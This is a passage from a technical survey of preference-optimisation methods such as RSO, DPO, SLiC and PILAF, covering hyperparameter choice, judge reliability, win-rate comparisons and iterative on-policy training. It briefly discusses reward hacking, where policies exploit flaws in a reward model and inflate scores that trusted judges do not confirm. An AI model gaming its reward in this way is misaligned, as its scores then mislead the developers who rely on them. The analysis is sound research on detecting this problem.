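This weakens Liu and colleagues' case for RSO. They argue that estimating a policy properly requires samples from that policy, but with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05 the samples come from a policy much closer to the base model than the one the loss estimates. They also tested matched settings, with both parameters at 0.5 and both at 0.05, and each did worse than the mismatched pair. If RSO's advantage came from sampling the policy being estimated, we would expect the matched settings to do well.

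Setting γ and β separately can be defended on practical grounds. RSO's labels record only which response won, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap Δ, and training never reaches the γ policy. Instead, γ sets how far the gap must widen before a correctly ranked pair has little effect on training. The loss on a pair falls to 0.127 when γΔ reaches 2, which means a gap of 4 nats at γ = 0.5, 40 at γ = 0.05 and 400 at γ = 0.005. On this view, γ is a training setting to tune alongside the learning rate and the stopping point, and β is a setting for choosing informative pairs. Tuning both is reasonable, but tuning them separately means giving up the claim that RSO estimates one particular optimal policy.

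### Choosing β in practice

These results suggest a procedure that settles most of the choice before training begins.

1. Generate about 1,000 responses to each of a hundred or so held-out prompts, using the decoding settings planned for training. Score them with the reward model and calculate σ for each prompt.
2. For a range of β from about 2σ down to 0.3σ, use the weights exp(r/β) to estimate the mean score and the KL divergence. This gives the frontier.
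3. Have people, or a strong model that played no part in building the reward model, score a random subset of the responses. Apply the same weights to these trusted scores and find the β at which their average peaks. If the peak is broad, take the larger β, which gives nearly the same quality with less movement.
4. Check that the planned pool can supply such responses. With normally distributed scores, a pool of 64 returns little more than its top eight once β falls below 0.6σ or so.
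5. Choose γ afterwards by training with several values. Compare the resulting policies with the trusted judge, and measure each one's KL divergence on its own responses, since β does not determine how far the trained policy moves.

The third step is noisier than one would expect from the number of responses. With normally distributed scores, 1,000 weighted responses carry as much information as about 370 unweighted ones at β = σ, but only about 18 at β = 0.5σ. At low β, the curve is therefore unreliable for any single prompt, and only the average over many prompts is useful. A few badly overrated responses also do the most damage at low β, which is another reason to prefer the larger β when the curve is unclear.

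When β is too low, the reward model's scores keep improving while the trusted judge's stay flat or fall. The accepted responses are nearly the same as those a top-eight rule would keep, and they often share a habit, such as padding or needless apology. When β is too high, the sampler accepts almost everything, the accepted responses score barely better than the supervised model's average, and training on them gives about the same result as training on unselected pairs. If the trusted judge's scores are still rising at the lowest β tested, the range should extend lower, with a larger pool to match.

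## How the methods compare in experiments

Most experiments on preference optimisation report a win rate, which is the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. The judge can be the reward model from training, a second reward model, a large language model or a person. These judges often disagree, sometimes enough to change which method ranks highest.

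### Four kinds of judge

Evaluating a policy with the reward model from training is the least expensive method and the least reliable. In RSO, the same model is used to select the responses, label the pairs and choose the checkpoint, so any error that the policy exploits also raises the win rate. In Liu and colleagues' largest summarisation run, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries was 98% according to the reward model, which agrees with people on 73% of pairs, and 86% according to a separate language model.

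A "gold" reward model is a second network that is not used to train the policy. In the earlier scaling experiments on over-optimisation, the gold model also produced the training labels, so its scores were correct by definition. Liu and colleagues instead trained their gold model on the same human comparisons as the first reward model, so both models can learn any misleading pattern in those comparisons. The gold model matched human choices only slightly more often than the first model did (76.1% against 73.2% on summaries, 70.2% against 69.8% on dialogue).

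Using a general-purpose language model as the judge avoids that problem. Liu and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L a few worked examples and collected eight verdicts on each comparison, four with the responses in swapped order, so that any bias towards the first response would cancel out. The judge could also return a tie, so a win rate of 41% does not imply a loss rate of 59%.

The wording of the judge's prompt can change which method wins. DPO's developers asked GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. DPO won 47% of the time when they asked only which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. People chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, and the developers concluded that GPT-4, when given the first prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people do.

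Small judges add random error as well. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods on 200 prompts each, using a 7-billion-parameter judge with an estimated accuracy of 70%. If the judge's errors are random, a model that truly wins 60% of comparisons appears to win 54%, and one that truly wins 70% appears to win 58%. The standard error with 200 prompts is 3.5 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish these two models.

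Human ratings come closest to what preference training aims for, but they are noisy too. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, two people agreed 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with GPT-4. People may also favour longer responses. To check for this, researchers can group responses by their length relative to the reference and compare quality within each group.

Finally, a win rate depends on how good the reference is. The references for Reddit posts are summaries that users wrote of their own posts, and a well-trained model now beats nearly all of them. When every method scores above 90%, the win rates are too close together to show much about which method is better.

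### The first results, from 2023

The first DPO experiment used a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. This made it possible to plot reward against KL divergence, the two quantities that the objective trades off. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that could use the classifier directly. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO's lower reward here was a failure of optimisation.

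GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts written by a 6-billion-parameter model trained with each method. DPO beat the human-written reference 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best decoding temperature. Human raters preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about 6 points. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

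The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. DPO's developers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they had used for DPO training. They used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO roughly matched it. The early evidence that DPO equals or beats PPO therefore comes only from experiments on film reviews and summaries.

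Later comparisons are less favourable to DPO. Song and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO on Reddit summaries, and Spangher and colleagues report that PPO had a slight advantage on several benchmarks in the open Tülu experiments. On their own benchmark, Spangher and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO, but they used a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training.

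SLiC's first test also used Reddit summaries. Zhao and colleagues started from a 770-million-parameter model whose summaries beat the reference 44.96% of the time, according to their ranking model. SLiC raised this to 82.92% using human preference pairs and 86.21% using the model's own samples. The second figure has an advantage because the same ranking model had ranked those samples for training. In a human test on 100 posts, raters chose SLiC's summary as the best of four 73% of the time. They chose the human reference 13% of the time, and the supervised model and a model fine-tuned on its own best samples 5% each.

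Zhao and colleagues then compared SLiC with an earlier 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, using summaries that its developers had released. Raters preferred SLiC's summaries by 66% to 34%. But SLiC's summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0, and when Zhao and colleagues grouped them by length, the two models were about equally good. A second version of SLiC, which used the pointwise scorer instead of the pairwise ranker, won by 56% to 44%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Matching a model almost eight times larger without reinforcement learning is still a good result for SLiC.

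### Three losses and three sources of pairs

Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic of the early comparisons. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with each combination of three losses and three sources of pairs, on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogues. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled the sampled pairs. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference text and includes RAFT and ReST for comparison. Wins were judged by the reward model from training ("Training") or by PaLM 2-L ("LM").

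| Loss | Source of pairs | Summaries: training | Summaries: gold | Summaries: LM | Dialogue: training | Dialogue: gold | Dialogue: LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | human pairs | 84.35 | 76.09 | 67.72 | 51.63 | 36.13 | 24.01 |
| Logistic (DPO) | supervised model | 88.63 | 78.14 | 69.02 | 85.09 | 58.65 | 39.56 |
| Logistic (DPO) | reward-weighted | 92.37 | 82.22 | 71.86 | 86.94 | 59.15 | 40.98 |
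| Hinge (SLiC) | human pairs | 86.92 | 79.76 | 60.54 | 35.95 | 27.56 | 15.69 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | supervised model | 90.15 | 80.19 | 67.34 | 80.82 | 54.55 | 30.66 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | reward-weighted | 93.36 | 84.40 | 69.26 | 82.21 | 55.22 | 32.56 |
| Hinge-norm | human pairs | 83.93 | 76.43 | 66.63 | 49.55 | 37.23 | 22.89 |
| Hinge-norm | supervised model | 88.04 | 76.57 | 68.46 | 82.40 | 56.55 | 35.96 |
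| Hinge-norm | reward-weighted | 92.80 | 83.45 | 70.84 | 84.44 | 57.75 | 38.58 |
| RAFT | best sample only | 74.84 | 68.51 | 53.77 | 58.21 | 40.00 | 24.99 |
| ReST | samples above a threshold | 49.03 | 46.17 | 34.36 | 43.48 | 30.33 | 15.58 |

Reward-weighted pairs, which RSO introduced, give the highest win rate for every loss, task and judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that RSO consistently outperforms DPO and SLiC. The ordering is hard to dispute, but the gains vary widely in size, and most of the largest have little to do with reward weighting.

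The judges can differ widely on the dialogue task. With the logistic loss and reward-weighted pairs, the policy wins 87% of comparisons according to the training reward model, 59% according to the gold model and 41% according to PaLM 2-L. The first figure alone would make the policy look better than the sample answers suggest. In one sample, a user asks for the fastest way to send a letter. The DPO model repeats the instruction to ask for a tracking number four times. The RSO model gives a coherent answer but recommends First Class mail, which is not the fastest option.

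### Most of the dialogue gain comes from the model's own samples

Moving from human pairs to reward-weighted pairs changes two things. First, the pairs come from the model's own samples and are labelled by a reward model. Second, those samples are selected to favour high rewards. The next table shows the effect of each change separately for the logistic loss, as judged by PaLM 2-L. It also includes the runs with an 11-billion-parameter policy and a cross-task test on news articles.

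| Policy and task | Human pairs | Supervised samples | Reward-weighted | Gain from own samples | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, summaries | 67.72 | 69.02 | 71.86 | 1.30 | 2.84 |
| 770 million, dialogue | 24.01 | 39.56 | 40.98 | 15.55 | 1.42 |
| 11 billion, summaries | 85.03 | 85.66 | 86.01 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 11 billion, dialogue | 52.80 | 66.79 | 70.26 | 13.99 | 3.47 |
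| 770 million, news | 37.36 | 38.63 | 39.71 | 1.27 | 1.08 |

On dialogue, using the model's own samples accounts for 92% of RSO's improvement over DPO with the small policy and 80% with the large one. Liu and colleagues report that RSO improves on DPO by a relative 33.1% with the large policy. This equals 17.5 points, of which 3.5 come from the weighting.

The first step probably gained so much on Anthropic's dialogues because much larger models wrote the responses in them. A 770-million-parameter model would almost never produce those responses, so comparisons between them provide little guidance about the responses it does produce. The first step gained about one point on the Reddit pairs, which came from models whose summaries were probably closer to the smaller model's own. RAFT's result fits this explanation. It imitated the model's own best samples, without comparisons, and did slightly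 better on dialogue than DPO did on human pairs (24.99% against 24.01%).

The first step also changes the number of training pairs, not just their source. Four pairs for each of 117,000 Reddit prompts make about 470,000, compared with 93,000 human pairs. Liu and colleagues also used the same loss scale, γ = 0.05, in all nine combinations, although they searched for a good γ using only reward-weighted pairs. DPO on human pairs might have done better with a different γ.

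The gains from weighting lie between 0.35 and 3.5 points. Some of that comes from starting with 64 candidates instead of eight, as the pairing experiments showed. The judge's figures also vary by about half a point, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs with different random seeds. A gain of 0.35 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The 2.84-point gain for the small policy on summaries is probably more than noise, since the other two losses also show gains of about two points there.

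In the news test, the supervised model and the reward model had both been trained only on Reddit, so the test measures how well the reward model transfers to a new kind of text. The two sampling methods could still generate and label summaries of news articles from the training set, while DPO on human pairs used no news data. Despite this advantage, the sampling methods gained only 2.35 points in total with the logistic loss, compared with 8.07 points when scored by the training reward model.

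### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues also hired crowd workers to compare the three sources of pairs. Three raters saw each document or dialogue with one response from each model, scored every response from 1 to 5, and picked the best. The table gives the share of cases in which the majority chose each model, with the average score in brackets.

| Task | Loss | Human pairs | Supervised samples | Reward-weighted |
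|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| Summaries | hinge-norm | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue | logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue | hinge-norm | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

These results are the strongest evidence for RSO. Raters chose it more than twice as often as DPO on both tasks, and the benefit from weighting was much larger in their ratings than in PaLM 2-L's.

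On summaries, however, the raters ranked the supervised samples last, below the human pairs, while all three automatic judges had ranked them second. Three-way voting could partly explain this. If the two models trained on sampled pairs write similar summaries, the slightly better one takes most of the votes and the other gets few, even if raters would have preferred it to the third model. But the average scores, which don't depend on voting, give the same order (3.74 for the supervised samples and 3.84 for the human pairs). For summaries, the human ratings contradict the simple conclusion that a model's own samples beat human pairs, and they suggest that the improvement came from selecting among the samples.

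A preference for length could explain why the human pairs came second. Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC produced longer summaries after training on human pairs than after training on the model's samples. Liu and colleagues don't control for length in their ratings, so it would help to know how long the summaries were.

The study is also fairly small, with 47 raters who each completed a median of 16 tasks, and the published results have no confidence intervals. Raters saw the two losses in separate tasks, so scores from different rows of the table aren't comparable. In dialogue, the model that used hinge-norm with human pairs scored 3.33, almost the same as the best logistic model, yet PaLM 2-L rated it far lower. One group of raters may have been more generous than the other.

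### Whether the loss matters

The logistic loss and the hinge-norm loss, which both divide by the supervised model's probabilities, performed about equally well in Liu and colleagues' grid of experiments. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the logistic loss scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With the gold model as the judge, each loss scored higher in three.

On summaries, SLiC's original hinge loss, which omits the supervised model, had the highest win rate with both reward models as judges for every source of pairs, but the lowest with PaLM 2-L as judge. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. If they are right, the hacking also raised the win rate under the gold reward model, as one might expect since both reward models had the same training data. On dialogue, the original hinge loss had the lowest win rate with every judge.

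Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested the losses on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Li trained it with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on pairs of its own answers to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The hinge variant, which keeps the division by the reference model, solved 49.87% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.76%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to +3.5 points. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding and checks it directly on a task where a program can verify the answers.

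Li concludes that none of the variants significantly outperforms DPO, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and the significance threshold had to allow for 19 comparisons. With five runs per method, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of seven or eight points. Li puts the detectable gap at one point, which does not fit the reported variation. ORPO, a variant that drops the reference model and adds ordinary supervised training, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant. The data rule out a large advantage for most variants, but not a moderate one.

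*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight pairwise and pointwise losses, tuning each separately over at least six values of its scale and four learning rates. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. Pointwise losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently. The table shows the win rate on Reddit summaries for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, for an 8-billion-parameter one.

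| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries, 3 billion | ArenaHard, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |
| None (supervised model) | | 35.6 | 2.6 |

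On summaries, seven of the eight losses score within 2.4 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. So most methods can no longer be told apart on the task that DPO, SLiC and RSO all used to show their advantages in 2023. On the harder benchmark, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one, which would happen by chance once in 70 times if the type of loss made no difference. The four pairwise losses still score close to each other. Tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same division between pairwise and pointwise losses.

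Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses to the constant that preference pairs leave undetermined. Pairwise losses don't depend on this constant, but pointwise losses can keep changing the average score for a prompt, which uses some of the network's capacity. On an easy task the network has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard one neither type of loss does well, so the difference should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

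Tuning mattered far more than the choice between tuned losses. ASFT's original form has no scale parameter. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points, and the same change raised ORPO's by 7.0. A gain of a few points over an untuned baseline is therefore very weak evidence that a new loss is better, and some of the comparisons in Liu and colleagues' grid have this problem.

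Rankings can also change with model size. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. In Li's main comparison, it did worst among the preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, scoring 38.7% on GSM8K against DPO's 49.1%. At 7 billion it did best among them, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions beat DPO by 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it by 7.4 points at 7 billion.

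Much of the reversal comes from formatting. Li's main measure accepts an answer only in a prescribed format. Under a more lenient rule that allows the answer to appear anywhere in the response, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters falls to about 80.9% and supervised fine-tuning's rises to about 80.3%, which narrows the gap between them from 9.4 points to 0.6. The differences also did not carry over to other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of competition problems.

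### Independent tests of RSO

Two outside groups have tested RSO, and neither found a clear advantage. Spangher and colleagues included it in their benchmark, which used the same two tasks as the 2023 papers, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and more than 3,500 training runs. They did not list RSO among the consistently strong methods, which were IPO, DPO, imitation of the best of n samples, and two reinforcement learning methods simpler than PPO (REINFORCE and GRPO).

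*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares RSO with its own method, DoRA, which reweights training examples to reduce the harm from synthetic responses that differ from human ones. The paper combined each method with three ranking losses, using a Mistral model and Anthropic's dialogues. DoRA had the higher win rate with two of the losses (58.5% against 54.0%, and 57.5% against 56.0%), and RSO with the third (46.5% against 43.5%). The paper says that RSO "consistently underperforms", but the third result contradicts this. With 400 test prompts, none of the three differences is much larger than the sampling error.

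Neither test gave RSO much to select from. The DoRA experiment generated eight responses per prompt and kept four. Spangher and colleagues' best RSO runs used a sample-count setting of four for summaries and two for dialogue. If rewards are normally distributed, keeping the best four of eight raises their average by 0.73 standard deviations, and keeping the best two of four raises it by 0.66. Keeping the best eight of 64, as RSO's original pool allows, raises it by about 1.6. If there are only two candidates and both go into the pair, no selection is possible.

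The DoRA experiment also differs from RSO in that its candidates came from Alpaca rather than the model being trained, so reweighting them could not give the optimal policy. These tests do show that RSO loses its advantage when it is implemented with less compute. A fair test of the weighting would use the same 64 candidates, reward model and number of pairs, and vary only the rule for choosing responses.

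### How recent work builds its pairs

Recent recipes such as those for LLM-jp-4 and Index SLM still train on the model's own scored samples, the part of RSO that produced the large gains on dialogue. Random acceptance is rarer, but *Ada-RS* applies it to models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. It draws equal numbers of candidates from each mode and adds a supervised term to the DPO loss for stability, much as SLiC did.

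Improving the responses has given smaller gains on newer models than the 2023 dialogue results might suggest. Kim and colleagues started from the openly released supervised version of Tülu 3 and compared their models both with ordinary DPO and with models trained without the step that improves the responses. Against the models trained without that step, theirs won 52.4% of comparisons after one round and 54.1% after two. The second round of training itself therefore probably accounts for a good deal of their 58.6% win rate against ordinary DPO.

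RSO's main weakness may be how it chooses the rejected response. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) divides the sampled responses to each prompt into seven groups by reward and builds a preference dataset from each of the 21 pairings. DPO worked well when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. A pool of 64 contains one or two responses that low. RSO would hardly ever use them, because it draws both responses in a pair from the same reward-weighted distribution. If rewards are normally distributed and β equals one standard deviation, about one in 700 draws from the optimal policy scores that low.

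## Repeating the procedure with the updated model

RSO draws all its candidates from the supervised model, and the policy in training gradually stops writing responses like them. Iterative and online methods keep the responses up to date by repeating the procedure with the updated model:

1. Generate responses to a batch of prompts with the current policy.
2. Have people, a reward model or a language model pick the better response in each pair.
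3. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO or a similar loss.
4. Return to step 1 with the trained policy.

Iterative training runs a few rounds, each with a large batch of prompts. Online training generates new responses at every update or every few updates. In both cases the developer also has to choose the reference model in the loss, which can stay fixed at the supervised model or change each round to the policy from the previous round.

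### Refreshing the reference compounds the weighting

Suppose that every round uses the same reward r and the same β, and finds the exact optimum. If the reference is the previous policy π_t, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z_t(x).

The previous policy has the same form, so the exponential factors multiply. After k rounds from the supervised model,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_sft(y|x) · exp(k·r(x,y)/β).

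After k rounds, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, the result is the optimal policy for a temperature of β/k. If β changes between rounds, the values of 1/β add up, so a round at β = 1 followed by a round at β = 0.5 gives the same policy as one round at β = 1/3. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that as the rounds continue, the policy converges to giving only the highest-reward response. If the reference stays fixed, every round has the same target, π*, and repetition only improves the estimate of it.

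The table shows four rounds with a refreshed reference in the four-response example, at β = 1.

| Round | Equivalent single β | Probability of D | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.293 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.34 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.858 | 0.12 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.946 | 0.04 | 2.72 |

Each step is smaller than the last because the policy has less and less room to move. A developer who measured only these steps might conclude that training was settling safely. Their sum also understates the drift, since they total 1.03 nats while the policy is 2.72 nats from where it started. The only reliable check is to measure the divergence from the original supervised model every round.

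In practice, a training round doesn't reach the exact optimum, and with binary labels the DPO loss may not have a finite optimum. β/k is therefore only a rough guide to how far the model drifts.

Kim, Yun and colleagues also describe a way to refresh the reference without compounding. Before each round, they subtract c·log(π_t/π_sft) from the reward. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio log(π_t/π_sft). Up to a constant for each prompt, exact rounds then give

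ℓ_{t+1} = (1 − c/β)·ℓ_t + r/β.

If c = β, the old log-ratio cancels and each round targets π* again. If c is smaller than β, the log-ratio converges to r/c, which corresponds to the optimal policy at temperature c. A developer can therefore take small steps with a large β and set the final temperature separately through c.

Label errors can also accumulate over rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on assistant dialogues for three rounds, refreshing the reference each time and flipping 10% of the labels. The win rate against the supervised model rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%. On prompts from a different dataset, it rose from 54.2% to 57.4%, then fell to 51.1%. Without flipped labels, the win rate on the original task rose every round and reached 63.9%, so refreshing the reference does not seem to cause the decline alone.

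As a remedy, Fu and Xue average the weights of all the policies so far, with learned coefficients, and use the result as the reference. This raised the third-round win rate with noisy labels to 68.4%. They didn't compare it with keeping the supervised model as the reference, which would also stop one round's errors from entering the next round's reference.

### Why online training did better than offline training

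The best-known investigation of this question is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), though the models it used are now small and old. The study trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled four public datasets. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly, while online training used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled fresh responses from the policy.

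Both methods therefore started from the same preference labels. Online training still had a higher win rate at most levels of KL divergence from the supervised model, and a higher peak on all four datasets. With either method, the win rate eventually fell as the divergence grew.

One possible explanation is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on dialogues from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance, which suggests that the policy generating the pairs must be close to the current one but need not be identical to it.

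Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because its responses are too poor. They replaced both responses in each pair with samples from the final online policy, but offline training on these much better responses barely improved the supervised model. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model. This counts against Liu and colleagues' claim that pairs should come from the best available policy. RSO is less exposed to this problem than its theory suggests, because it only selects among responses that the supervised model generated.

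More accurate ranking also does not explain why the online policies wrote better responses. Judged by implicit reward, they ranked about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, or slightly fewer, while the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly.

Changing the loss gave a less clear result. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the preferred response in each pair, online training kept its advantage over offline training on most tasks, but training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Coverage may explain the gap for this kind of imitation, even though it doesn't for IPO. With larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly, while the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed faster on two of three tasks. The ablations show that no single factor explains the whole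 advantage in the main experiments, but several could contribute.

Kim, Yun and colleagues offer a theory of why sampling from the updated policy helps. The first batch has to be large enough to include some of the good responses that the supervised model rarely gives. After training on it, the policy gives such responses more often, so the next batch is more informative. The number of comparisons needed depends on C, which measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target; ε, the error that the developer will accept; and R, the largest possible distance between the two policies' parameters. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, offline training needs C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 5, these formulas give 100,000 comparisons for offline training and about 3,900 for on-policy DPO.

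The constants can be large, and the proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a simple policy class that contains π*. The proof also suggests dividing a labelling budget so that large batches come at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

### How often to update the generator

If the policy generates new responses after every update, training has to wait for generation. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tests how many updates can run before that wait is needed. Its experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and copy the trained weights to the response generator every s updates. For user requests, a reward model picks the best and worst response to each prompt to form a pair. For mathematics, a program checks the answers, and each pair consists of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on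 two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two benchmarks of user requests, judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
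| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well on mathematics as updating it every step, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of online training while generating responses in large parallel batches. Offline DPO also used the starting model's own responses, so the gap between the second and third rows comes from keeping the responses current.

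### Tilting the samples in two directions

Once a first trained model exists, its own responses are the obvious source of new pairs. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, argue that plain samples from it are slightly wrong for the logistic loss. For a pair of responses, let a be the true difference in reward and b the difference in the policy's implicit rewards. The gradient of the expected DPO loss contains the term σ(a) − σ(b), while the gradient of the true objective J contains a − b. When the two differences are close,

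σ(a) − σ(b) ≈ (a − b) / (2 + e^b + e^(−b)).

The denominator is 4 when b = 0 and about 9.5 when b = 2. DPO therefore gives too little weight to errors on pairs that the policy already separates widely. Sampling each pair in proportion to the denominator would cancel the distortion.

PILAF does this with two extra policies, built from the current policy's implicit reward r_θ:

π₊ ∝ π_θ · exp(r_θ) and π₋ ∝ π_θ · exp(−r_θ).

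The first exaggerates what the policy has learned so far, and the second partly undoes it. A pair with one response from each has probability proportional to π_θ(y₁)·π_θ(y₂)·(e^b + e^(−b)), counting both orders. A pair with both responses from π_θ supplies the remaining 2. With the right mixture of the two kinds of pair, the DPO gradient matches the gradient of J, apart from an error that depends on the square of a − b. The squared loss of reward-model distillation doesn't need this correction, because its gradient already contains a − b.

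The exact mixture depends on the product of the two tilted policies' normalising constants, which are as hard to compute as Z. Feng and colleagues set both constants to 1, so half the pairs are plain and half are tilted. The true product is never below 1 and grows with the spread of the implicit rewards. If these rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 73% of the pairs in the exact mixture are tilted. The even split therefore suits a policy whose implicit rewards don't vary much.

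To generate text from π₊, PILAF combines the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its token probabilities. It multiplies the current policy's logits by 1 + β and subtracts β times the reference model's logits. For π₋, it multiplies the current policy's logits by 1 − β and adds β times the reference model's. This is approximate because it tilts each token's probabilities without averaging over the ways the response might continue. Each tilted response requires running both models, so a pair takes three model runs on average instead of two.

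Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with β = 0.1 and Anthropic's dialogues. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and to measure the results. They compared PILAF with plain sampling, a best-of-8 rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, and a hybrid method that draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference.

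| Sampling | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: J | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the highest reward and the highest J in both settings. The iterative comparison covers only the second round, because in the first round the policy equals the reference and the tilts vanish. PILAF reached the baselines' final reward about halfway through the second round, and Feng and colleagues estimate that it reduced labelling and computing by over 40%. The saving on labels is more convincing than the saving on computing. Each PILAF pair takes 50% more computing to generate, so 40% fewer pairs would reduce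 the computing used for generation by only about 10%.

In another online test, both methods started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With plain sampling, the KL divergence rose quickly while the reward gains shrank. PILAF was unstable at first but ended with higher reward and much lower divergence. None of these tests shows how PILAF performs with a flawed reward model, because the labeller's scores served as the ground truth.

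### How much faster the tilted samples converge

A very similar mixture appears in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025), which studies how many gradient steps DPO needs. The analysis assumes a policy with a separate parameter for each response, rewards between 0 and 1, and gradients without sampling noise. The error is the largest difference, over all pairs of responses, between the true reward gap and the implicit one.

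| Sampler | Bound on the error after T steps | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over responses | 0.588^T | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Uniform, mixed with tilts by implicit reward | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Uniform, mixed with tilts by true reward | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.008 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

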